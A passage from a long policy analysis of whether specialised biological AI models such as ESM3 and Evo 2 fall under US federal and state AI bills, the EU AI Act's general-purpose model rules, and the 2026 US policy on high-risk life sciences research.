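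The biology branch might eventually have covered a model. At the growth rate Epoch AI first estimated, a successor to Evo 2 could have crossed the threshold in under two years, though the later slowdown made that less likely.

The biology branch could have mattered for one kind of model, a frontier chatbot adapted for biology. The bill counted the "total quantity" of compute, which plausibly includes the original training, and it treated anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer. If a company had turned a chatbot trained with 2 × 10^26 operations into a biology specialist that was no longer much use for anything else, the general-purpose branch might not have covered the result, but the biology branch would have. The drafters probably had models like this in mind at least as much as protein models, since the bill's findings refer to "broadly capable, general purpose" models.

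The third condition extended the bill to foreign models that Americans can use, such as xTrimoPGLM-100B, which the Commerce Department's proposed rule under the 2023 order would not have covered. Read literally, it also excluded models that nobody outside the developer could use yet, even though the bill's main duties applied before release. A court would probably have read "accessible" to include models that the developer was about to release, because otherwise the evaluation would not have applied to any model.

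### The same words without the compute condition

The obvious fix is to remove the compute condition from the biology branch. The definition would then cover any model "designed to produce outputs relating to biology" that people in the United States can use, which would completely change the results for the test models.

| Test model | Compute compared with 10^26 FLOP | S. 5616 as written | Without the compute condition |
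|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | About 93 times below | Not covered | Covered |
| ESM3-open | About 37,000 times below | Not covered | Covered |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | About 170 times below | Not covered | Covered |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | About 44 times below | Not covered | Covered |
| Galactica-120B | Far below | Not covered | Covered, as a general or a scientific model |
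| AlphaFold 2 | Far below | Not covered | Covered |
| Small fine-tuned predictor | Far below | Not covered | Covered, if people in the US can use it |
| General language-model agent | Around or above for the largest | Covered above the threshold | Covered |

The phrase "relating to" covers almost any connection to biology. It would include the outputs of an app that identifies birds from photographs, a program that counts cells on a microscope slide, and the model from the first section that sorts yeast enzymes by heat tolerance. Nearly all of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey would qualify if Americans could use them, and each developer would have to run a weapons-risk evaluation before release.

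The new office could not have reviewed that many models. The bill authorised $50 million for it, or about $42,000 for each model in the survey, and that money also had to pay for its work on chatbots, computer chips and cloud providers. The office could choose which models to review, so it might have ignored most of them. But the bill required every developer of a covered model to evaluate it, whether or not the office reviewed it.

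As written, the biology branch was severely under-inclusive, and without the compute condition it would have been extremely over-inclusive. An intermediate version could give the biology branch its own lower compute threshold, as the 2023 order did. That would exclude the bird app, but also the small pathogen predictor, because neither compute nor the word "biology" distinguishes a worrying small model from a harmless one.

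### What "designed to" tests

"Designed to" refers to the developer's purpose, which a regulator would judge from evidence such as project plans, training data, published tests and marketing. This evidence exists before the model is finished, so the criterion is convenient for a rule that applies before release. Its weakness is that misuse usually means using a tool for something its developer never intended.

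When a definition lists a field as broad as biology, most developers would struggle to avoid it by describing their model differently. EvolutionaryScale trained and tested ESM3 on proteins and published it as a protein model, so it could not credibly claim that the model's biological outputs were incidental. Listing chemistry alongside biology also prevents developers from avoiding the definition by presenting a tool for designing drug-like molecules as chemistry software.

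Evasion would be easier with models trained on data from several fields. A company could train a model on DNA, sensor readings, music and computer logs, and describe it as a tool for finding patterns in long sequences. It could argue that the model isn't general-purpose in the way a chatbot is, and that biology is only one use customers have found for it. The model might then fall outside both branches even if it handled DNA as well as a specialist model does. A regulator could answer that the company chose to include DNA and so must have meant the model to produce it, but the outcome would depend on an argument about the company's intentions.

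A purpose test that refers to "biology" covers almost every biological tool, but if drafters narrowed the subject to "outputs that make pathogens more dangerous", it would cover almost none, because very few developers design for that. A laboratory that predicts the properties of viruses to help vaccine makers has designed its model for vaccine work, whatever else the model can do. Choosing a subject in between wouldn't fix this, because whether a tool helps make vaccines or causes harm often depends on who uses it.

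S. 5616 included a test of what models can do, but only for models that its definition covered. The evaluation had to measure whether a model raised the risk above a "baseline", which the bill defined as a person's ability to create a threat without access to a covered model. Since specialised biological models weren't covered, whatever they made possible counted towards the baseline. As those tools improved, the baseline would have risen, and the evaluation would have become easier for a chatbot to pass.

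The bill would also have required the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress "recommended changes, if any" to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do in the listed risk areas. This provision is headed "Alternate definition" but does not contain one, and any recommended change would have taken effect only if Congress passed another law. S. 5616 never left committee and lapsed when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, about two weeks after the bill was introduced.

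### California, New York and the generality condition

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. It applies to a "frontier model", which is a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the statute, a foundation model must be "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output", and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

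Evo 2 probably isn't a foundation model under SB 53, although biologists often call it one. It clearly adapts to many tasks, and its training data, DNA from across life, is arguably broad. But it produces DNA sequences and scores for mutations, so it isn't designed for generality of output in any ordinary sense. ESM3 has a slightly better claim because it handles sequences, structures and functional descriptions, but all of these describe proteins. A specialised biological model would therefore probably stay outside SB 53 even if it used a hundred times as much training compute.

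New York's RAISE Act originally used a different definition. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, along with some models distilled from them. It had no generality condition, so a sufficiently large biological model would have qualified. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. No specialised test model comes near the compute threshold in either version.

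Illinois has since passed its own law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as frontier-AI legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The federal texts of mid-2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026). The draft uses SB 53's three conditions for a foundation model and its threshold of 10^26 operations. On July 23, the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which kept the three conditions and the threshold. *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) lists that version as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

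Both texts add the compute for fine-tuning to the compute for the original training run, which settles a question the 2023 order left open. But the generality condition creates a new gap. If a company turns a frontier chatbot into a biology specialist, the new model easily exceeds the compute threshold, but the company can argue that it designed the model for biology and not for "generality of output". That argument could take the model out of the definition, whereas S. 5616 would have kept it in.

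Biology appears in these texts only as a type of harm. The July bill defines catastrophic risk to include a frontier model's help with a biological weapon, if that help "is not publicly available" and could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot developer therefore has to consider biological misuse, but the developer of a protein model doesn't, even if the possible harm is similar.

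Leaving out biological tools may also weaken the rule for chatbots. The July bill excludes information that is publicly accessible "from a source other than a foundation model". An open-weights biological model probably isn't a foundation model under the bill. If such a tool can produce the same result as a chatbot, the chatbot's developer could argue that the information was already publicly accessible. The better reading is that a result nobody has generated yet isn't publicly accessible, but the bill doesn't settle this.

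Coverage also depends on the developer's size. Under the June draft, a developer must have more than $50 million in annual revenue to count as a frontier developer, and many universities do. The July bill drops that condition for its basic tier but reserves most duties for developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Universities make most biological models, but hardly any university or research institute spends that much on AI.

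The June draft could have left biological tools less regulated than before. For three years, it would have overridden state laws that specifically target AI model development, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. If a state had required developers of biological models to remove certain pathogen data before training, the draft would probably have displaced that law without replacing it with a federal duty. The July bill was narrower. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes a ban on new state duties concerning frontier AI's catastrophic risks, which would seem to leave room for state rules on smaller biological models.

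### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI in December 2026

As of early December 2026, three newer proposals were pending in Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a state could still write its own rules for biological tools.

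Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. If it keeps the July definition, specialised biological models remain outside it, both because they use too little compute and because they are not general-purpose.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Schiff's announcement, which Targeted News Service carried on December 3, describes the bill's target as "the most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development. In biology, the most advanced model may not be the most dangerous, because a small model trained on sensitive data could be more dangerous than a much larger one.

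The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), refers to "federal safety requirements for frontier artificial intelligence" without defining "frontier". If the word means what it does in SB 53, ESM3 and Evo 2 fall outside the act. Jacobs calls the proposal "built to adapt as the technology changes". Its ability to adapt to biology depends on whether the regulator may add specialised models to the definition or only adjust the rules for general ones.

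### Why drafters set the bar high

Sponsors have been fairly open about why they want a high threshold. Under S. 5616, new requirements should "not bar new entrants who will help drive innovation and discovery". Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" and that the bill focused on a "handful of companies". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal set its compute threshold deliberately high to capture frontier models and leave routine commercial AI alone.

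A high compute threshold works well for chatbots. A start-up can tell from its computing budget that the law doesn't apply to it, without hiring a lawyer to interpret "dangerous", and an agency can check the figure. The few companies above the threshold can afford to comply.

Exempting small developers to spare them a regulatory burden works poorly in biology, where they build most of the tools and the exemption therefore covers nearly the whole field. That may be right for most models, which pose limited risks, but it also exempts the few that might deserve attention. The drafters may have decided to deal with chatbots first. Their stated reasons concern the burden on small companies and don't amount to a finding that specialised biological models are safe.

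Even a tenfold cut in the threshold would change little for now. In October 2026, the investor David Sacks criticised a draft bill from the AI company Anthropic that, by his account, set the threshold at 10^25 operations. He objected that the draft would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Evo 2's training compute is still about 4.4 times below 10^25. A somewhat larger successor could cross that threshold, but the law would cover it only if its definition had no generality condition.

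The July FRONTIER Act would also have made it hard to correct a threshold that proved too high. It required the regulator to account for better algorithms and set thresholds that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk and no others. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, yet the regulator could only "increase" it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a broader or narrower definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Under SB 53, California's technology department recommends updates each year, starting in 2027, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. If a biological model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations turned out to be dangerous, none of these three provisions would let an agency regulate it without legislative approval.

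## The EU AI Act and its test of generality

The generality condition that probably keeps specialised biological models out of California's SB 53 has a counterpart in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), where it matters more. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce the dangers their models create only if those models are classed as general-purpose "with systemic risk". A model must qualify as a "general-purpose AI model" before it can be placed in that class, so the developer of a model that doesn't qualify is exempt from these duties, however much harm the model could do.

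Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of products by other developers. The Act doesn't define generality or specify how many tasks make a wide range.

The duties at the first step are mostly paperwork. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two. None of these duties requires a developer to consider misuse, although the training data summary might reveal whether a protein model was trained on data from viruses.

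Under Article 51, the second step, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes this of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties also apply to open-source developers.

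The rules have applied since August 2, 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025, such as ESM3 and Evo 2, would have until August 2027 to comply, if the Act covers those models.

### What the recitals and annexes suggest

EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the law's purpose. Recitals don't create duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Several recitals in the AI Act are relevant to biological models, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

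Recital 98 offers the strongest support for including ESM3. It suggests treating a model as significantly general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. In self-supervision, the training data supplies its own answers, as when ESM3 was trained to predict hidden parts of proteins. The smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters, so a literal reading of the recital makes every version of ESM3 general, along with Evo 2 and xTrimoPGLM-100B. That reading would also make a billion-parameter weather model general, so the drafters probably did not mean parameter counts to settle the question for every kind of data.

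Recital 99 calls large generative models a "typical example" of a general-purpose AI model because they can flexibly produce content "such as in the form of text, audio, images or video". ESM3 also generates content flexibly, and "such as" leaves the list open, but proteins are very different from the forms listed. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, take the recital as a sign that legislators were thinking of the very broad abilities that come with human language.

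Two other passages mention biology directly. Recital 110 counts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the systemic risks, including the ways models could lower barriers to developing weapons. Annex XIII, which lists what the Commission should consider when it designates a model, gives "biological sequences" as an example of a type of input and output. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the legislators had biological risks in mind.

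That seems right, but it doesn't make a protein model general, because both passages concern models that have already passed the first step. Recital 110 makes sense for a chatbot that explains laboratory methods, and the annex for a general model that can also read DNA. The passages do show a mismatch between the harms the Act is meant to prevent and the models it covers, since a specialised model could contribute to the same harm without being covered.

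The European Commission once seemed open to a broader reading. Its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers that predates its formal guidelines, states that a model could achieve generality within a single modality, meaning one type of input or output, "if the modality is flexible enough". It adds that this could also be true of models developed or modified to be good at several tasks "in a specific domain". A lawyer arguing for ESM3's inclusion could quote that second statement, but an opponent could answer that it describes something like a chatbot adapted for medicine, which can still write a poem or a contract.

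### The Commission's language criterion

The European Commission set out its current position in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

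Paragraph 17 contains an "indicative criterion" with two conditions:

training compute above 10^23 FLOP AND able to generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from text

The compute figure is the Commission's translation of Recital 98 into a single number. It chose 10^23 as the amount that developers typically use to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the standard formula, such a model crosses the threshold after

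10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

or 17 trillion. The Commission considers that scale typical of the models it looked at, which learn from text and similar data. But it is about eight times as much as all the protein sequences that Epoch AI counted in public databases.

The open version of ESM3 meets the parameter count in Recital 98, but its training took roughly 37 times less compute than the threshold the Commission derived from the same recital. To cross that threshold, its developers would have had to train it on about 12 trillion tokens, or every public protein sequence five or six times over.

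The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, first proposed a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025). Even that was almost four times too high to include ESM3-open. The Commission then raised the threshold because its examples of models below 10^23 FLOP came from academic groups and research non-profits that had trained them only for research. It considered those models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. That may be fair for language models, but universities and institutes build most biological tools.

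The Commission explains the second condition in paragraph 19. It reasons that models can use language "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and that no other modality gives them such a wide range of abilities. Models that make images or video from text are narrower, but their output is flexible enough to serve many distinct tasks.

Paragraph 20 allows exceptions to the criterion. A model that meets it isn't a general-purpose model if it "exceptionally" lacks generality, and a model that doesn't meet it is one if it "exceptionally" displays significant generality and competently performs a wide range of tasks. The Commission's FAQ describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule".

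The guidelines then give examples of models that would be out of scope. In most of the examples, the model is trained with 10^24 FLOP of compute, about the same as the large ESM3. One only transcribes speech, another only sharpens images, and a third only writes music. Two others can't produce language or images: a model that plays chess or video games, and a model of "weather patterns or physical systems".

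The large ESM3 exceeds the compute threshold by a factor of about 11. It produces protein sequences, atomic coordinates and keywords that describe a protein's function. The keywords are the closest of these to human language, but they are labels, and the model can't write a sentence with them. On an ordinary reading, it therefore fails paragraph 17 and would qualify as a general-purpose model only under the exception in paragraph 20.

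One reason the Commission used a criterion like this is that many organisations have to work out whether the rules apply to them, and a developer can check compute and output type without running tests. Because the criterion is so simple, unusual models have to be argued about one at a time.

### Two ways to include ESM3

*Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025), by a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins, gives the most developed argument that the guidelines could cover biological models. It proposes two readings, either of which the AI Office could adopt without changing the Act.

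On the first reading, proteins count as a language. ESM3 processes and generates sequences of amino acids, whose combinations carry meaning somewhat as words do in a sentence, and the chip company Nvidia has described Evo 2 as using the "language of life". Paragraph 17 refers to "language" without the word "human". The phrase "natural language" appears in the guidelines' examples, but Hopkins notes that the examples aren't exhaustive.

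A footnote in the guidelines gives this reading some further support. In it, the Commission counts computer code as text, so "language" in paragraph 17 can't mean only the languages people speak. Evo 2's output is also a string of letters.

Qureshi and colleagues reply that the reasons in paragraph 19 only make sense for human language. A chatbot can explain an idea to its user, store knowledge in a form people can read, and reason in steps people can follow. A protein model does none of this through the sequences it generates. Qureshi and colleagues add that the reference to speech suggests the Commission meant human language.

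They have the better argument here. Programmers read and write code, so counting it as language is a much smaller stretch than counting any rule-governed string of symbols. Chess players record their games in a notation with strict rules, and the Commission would hardly have used a chess model as an example of failing the language test if such notation were enough to pass it.

In a second reading, based on paragraph 20, Hopkins considers whether a model can be general within biology. Hopkins compares ESM3's ability to work across sequence, structure and function with the communication, knowledge storage and reasoning that the Commission associates with language. The comparison with image models is more persuasive. The Commission accepts that image models are narrower than language models but includes them because their flexible output suits many tasks. Hopkins argues that the same is true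 of biological models, especially since one tool's output can become another's input.

Qureshi and colleagues list the tasks that ESM3 performs: generating new sequences, predicting structures, finding sequences to fit a structure, annotating functions, and designing proteins over several rounds. A protein engineer would see these as distinct jobs that used to need separate programs, though they look like variations on a single job to someone comparing ESM3 with a chatbot. The Act doesn't settle which view to take. Qureshi and colleagues accept that its text is ambiguous, but they think the guidelines resolve the ambiguity against counting biological models as general-purpose.

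They rely partly on the list of examples, and consider the chess model and the model of physical systems a close match for ESM3. They also cite the music model, which may sing lyrics and still fall outside the definition, and infer that a model with no human language at all "plainly cannot" qualify. This inference is weak because the Commission excludes the music model for doing only one thing, which is little evidence about a model that does several things without language. The example of physical systems also depends on the model performing only "a narrow set of tasks", and the two sides disagree about whether that describes ESM3.

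Their analysis also doesn't discuss paragraph 20, the basis for Hopkins's second reading, so that reading is still possible. Its main weakness is that the word "exceptionally" suits a single surprising model better than a family of models. Still, only a few biological models are as broad as ESM3 or Evo 2, so the Commission could include them and such inclusions would remain exceptional.

Neither side thinks the Act clearly covers ESM3 today. Hopkins writes that developers may reasonably conclude their models are outside it, and Qureshi and colleagues find that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3. They disagree about how much the Commission would have to change.

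Qureshi and colleagues focus on the open version of ESM3 because anyone can run it, but they mistakenly credit it with the training compute of the largest version. They therefore find that even the smallest ESM3 passes the compute condition by a factor of ten. With the correct figure, the open model fails both conditions in paragraph 17. This strengthens their conclusion that the guidelines exclude it, but it also means that relaxing the language condition alone wouldn't be enough to include it.

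The table shows how the first step applies to the eight test models, leaving aside the research exemption.

| Test model | Guidelines on an ordinary reading | If proteins and DNA count as language | If generality within biology is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | Probably not general-purpose | General-purpose | Probably general-purpose |
| ESM3-open | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose, too little compute | Possibly, since paragraph 20 sets no minimum compute |
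| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Probably not general-purpose | General-purpose | Possibly |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Probably not general-purpose | General-purpose | Probably general-purpose |
| Galactica-120B | General-purpose | General-purpose | General-purpose |
| AlphaFold 2 | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose | No, it mainly does one task |
| Small fine-tuned predictor | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose | No, it does one task |
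| General language-model agent | General-purpose, with systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | Same | Same |

Neither of Hopkins's readings covers the small pathogen predictor. Before the guidelines existed, Halstead had also pointed out that some potentially risky tools perform only a few biological tasks, so a test of generality can't include them however broadly the Commission applies it.

Adding text to a biological model makes the EU AI Act more likely to cover it, because a model that learns English as well as proteins is more likely to count as general-purpose. Adding text had the opposite effect under the 2023 US order. Halstead expected the EU Act to cover such combined models. A developer can stay outside the Act by leaving language out, and loses little by doing so, because a protein model doesn't need it.

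### Getting from general-purpose to systemic risk

If the Commission accepted one of Hopkins's readings, EvolutionaryScale would have to give regulators documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. It would have to assess whether anyone could misuse ESM3 only if the model also passed the second step.

The large ESM3 used about a ninth of the training compute set by the 10^25 threshold, and no other biological test model reaches it. The Commission would therefore have to designate each model individually, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it.

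The standard for designation fits specialised models poorly. A model needs capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. Compared with the best chatbots, a protein model fails at almost everything they do. The Commission has more room to designate one based on its "impact", because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health and security. Qureshi and colleagues add that ESM3 is a leading model in its own field and that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences.

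The Commission would also need evidence of the risk. Qureshi and colleagues argue that the Article 55 duties should apply to ESM3, but they base this on their own qualitative ratings of published documentation and acknowledge that they didn't measure anything. Those ratings may be enough to justify a closer look, but they would be a weak basis for a legal decision that the developer could contest. Six months after a designation, the developer may also ask the Commission to reassess it on new grounds.

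Hopkins prefers general guidance to decisions on individual models, because such decisions could be inconsistent and could miss any model that nobody brings to the AI Office. This is a good argument for using guidance to settle which models count as general-purpose. But that guidance wouldn't by itself impose risk duties on any of these models, because they would still be below the threshold for systemic risk.

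The Commission could also make the second step less dependent on individual decisions. It can adjust the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and according to its earlier questions and answers, it could also add thresholds. In principle, it could set a lower one for models of biological sequences, as the 2023 US order did. But this power is meant to keep the test in line with the most advanced models, and a court might object if the Commission used it to single out a field. The new threshold would also apply only to models that had already passed the test of generality.

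A different gap affects chatbots that another company adapts for biology. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a company takes a chatbot trained with 10^25 FLOP and trains it further on DNA, using as much compute as Evo 2 needed in total:

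(2.25 × 10^24) ÷ 10^25 = 22.5%

The company stays below one third, even though it has added as much biological training as Evo 2 received. But the fraction is only an indication of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still hold such a company responsible.

### High-risk systems and research models

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems. In the Act's terms, a system is a finished product that contains a model. Whether a dangerous biological tool counts as high-risk depends mostly on the purpose its provider intends, because most of the category consists of uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control.

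Halstead gives two reasons why biological tools probably don't qualify. Their developers don't intend anyone to use them for weapons, and Annex III doesn't list biological weapons as an area of risk. The Commission can add uses within the existing areas, but adding a new area requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states.

Adding an area wouldn't solve much, because the category would still depend on intended purpose and so would have the same problem as the "designed to" wording in S. 5616.

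A Commission draft from May 2026 might soften this a little. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, the draft would treat high-risk uses as intended if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't rule them out. Annex III doesn't currently list any sensitive type of biological work, but if it ever did, a broad protein-design service might qualify as high-risk unless its provider excluded that work.

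A second branch of the high-risk category covers the safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. A program that proposes new enzymes doesn't normally perform a safety function in a product. EU legislators narrowed this branch in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for product components.

The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Hopkins reads this exemption narrowly and considers the large ESM3 outside it, because the model also has commercial uses. That seems correct, since EvolutionaryScale sells access to it.

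Academic models are harder to classify. The exemption seems to depend on why the developer made the model and put it into service. A university group that builds a pathogen predictor for its own studies therefore has a good claim to the exemption, but the claim weakens if the group also releases the model for drug companies to use. Halstead doubts that the exemption clearly applies to open-source biological tools, because nobody can know whether the people who download them use them only for research. However, a stranger's later misuse doesn't change the developer's original purpose.

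Universities could also appeal to the Act's definition of a market. A developer places a model on the market by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example, so free release alone doesn't exempt a developer. A laboratory with no commercial activity could still argue that it hasn't supplied a product. The Arc Institute might make this argument for Evo 2, although the guidelines leave such questions to case-by-case assessment.

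ESM3-open is an example of how these exemptions can interact. A company, EvolutionaryScale, released it, so it probably meets the commercial test even though the download is free. Qureshi and colleagues describe this version as free for academic and research purposes, but under the guidelines, a licence limited to research or non-commercial use doesn't count as free and open-source. If the Commission ever treated the model as general-purpose, EvolutionaryScale might therefore have to provide the full documentation, even though most people would call the model open.

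### Proposed remedies and what happened in 2026

Qureshi and colleagues regard designation as the easiest short-term remedy. The Commission would interpret "generality" broadly enough to include ESM3, then use its power under Article 51 to designate it as a model with systemic risk. This would require no new legislation, and if the company challenged the designation in court, the judges might clarify what generality means.

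Designation works best for a commercial model behind a controlled interface, because the developer can still change who has access. Designating ESM3-open would not affect the copies people have already downloaded. The Commission would also have to find each new model and build a case for designating it. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those aren't enough. A developer who believes the Act doesn't apply has little reason to start such a discussion.

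Revising the guidelines would reach more models at once, and the Commission can do it alone. Qureshi and colleagues suggest dropping the language condition, adding an exception to it, or adding a test for models that perform many tasks within one specialised field. Dropping the condition would cover too many models, because every model above 10^23 FLOP would be presumed general and the developers of weather and chess models would have to rebut that presumption under paragraph 20. A test of generality within a field would be narrower, but a weather model that handles many forecasting tasks might still pass it.

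A more precise change would be to add biological sequences to the list of outputs in paragraph 17. With the compute condition unchanged, the criterion would then cover the large ESM3, Evo 2 and xTrimoPGLM-100B, but not ESM3-open, AlphaFold 2 or the small predictor. Developers would have a clear answer about whether their models were covered, which a broad reading of "language" would not give them. But the guidelines would then contain a special rule for biology that is hard to derive from the word "general", and a court wouldn't have to follow it.

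The Commission doesn't appear to have taken either course by the summer of 2026. Mayer Brown's summary, dated July 30, still gives the test as 10^23 FLOP plus the ability to generate language, images or audio, and it mentions no designation of a biological model. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives essentially the same test but dates the guidelines to July 18, 2025, while Mayer Brown gives 2026 dates.

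Amending the Act would be slower but could cover more models. Qureshi and colleagues propose letting the Commission designate any model that meets the criteria in Annex XIII, whether or not it is general-purpose. The Commission could then, in principle, designate a small model trained on sensitive data, which the other two remedies would not cover.

As well as changing Article 51, legislators would have to rewrite Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of general-purpose models, and Article 55, which imposes its duties on the developers of those models. They would also need a new standard for designation, because a narrow pathogen predictor will never match the most advanced models overall and would be regulated for what it can do in one area.

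The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on July 8, amended the Act in response to complaints that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It postpones the high-risk rules, bans AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, and moves machinery under separate product rules. Mayer Brown's account of the amendments includes none to the definition of a general-purpose model or to Article 51. A law meant to simplify the Act was unlikely to extend it to new developers, but its adoption shows that legislators can change the text within two years of its entry into force.

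The last proposal is to regulate biological models outside the AI Act. Qureshi and colleagues mention export controls, which don't currently list the weights of biological AI models, and the European Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in 2025 to strengthen the biotechnology and biomanufacturing industries. They suggest that these kinds of EU biosecurity initiatives could include a duty to assess the risks of biological AI tools, though in 2026 they said the initiatives were still at an early stage.

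The Biotech Act's main purpose could make such an addition difficult. The Centre for Future Generations' *Submission to the public consultation for the European Biotech Act* noted growing biosecurity concerns, but its three priority actions were a network of manufacturing facilities, long-term investment in production capacity, and rules to enable manufacturing that uses AI. The AI oversight in that last priority concerns whether automated production is safe and reliable. A model that proposes a new protein on a researcher's computer raises a different problem, and a rule for factories wouldn't apply to it.

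A biotechnology law would still have one advantage over the AI Act, because its scope wouldn't have to depend on whether a model is general. It could apply to a small predictor as easily as to ESM3, provided that its drafters found another way to identify the few tools that need a risk assessment.

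## US rules on experiments, DNA orders and exports

A government can also regulate what people do with the results of AI tools without defining the tools themselves. A protein or genome in a file can't infect anyone until someone makes it. That person has to plan an experiment, usually has to buy synthetic DNA, and may also ship equipment or materials across a border. The United States has rules for each of these steps, and they apply in the same way whether a design came from Evo 2, a small academic model or a scientist working by hand.

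### The 2024 research policy and its replacement

In May 2024, the White House issued a policy on two kinds of federally funded research. One was "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research whose results someone could easily misuse. The other was work that might make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic. Scientists had to check whether a project involved a covered pathogen or toxin and was likely to have one of several listed outcomes. If so, their institution and funder had to review it.

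For in silico research, the 2024 policy encouraged institutions to watch for computational models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen or toxin, but it didn't require them to review such models. The policy took effect on May 6, 2025, one day after President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing officials to revise or replace it.

The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20 and released on July 28. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier frameworks were built around a limited list of regulated pathogens, while the new one considers the potential consequences of the research. The new approach is better suited to AI-designed organisms, because a list of known pathogens can't include one that nobody has made yet.

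The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Its definition has three conditions:

research with a biological agent AND (seeks, achieves or substantially risks a listed outcome) AND could have "significant negative societal consequences"

The seven listed outcomes are:

- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or vaccination against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
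- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

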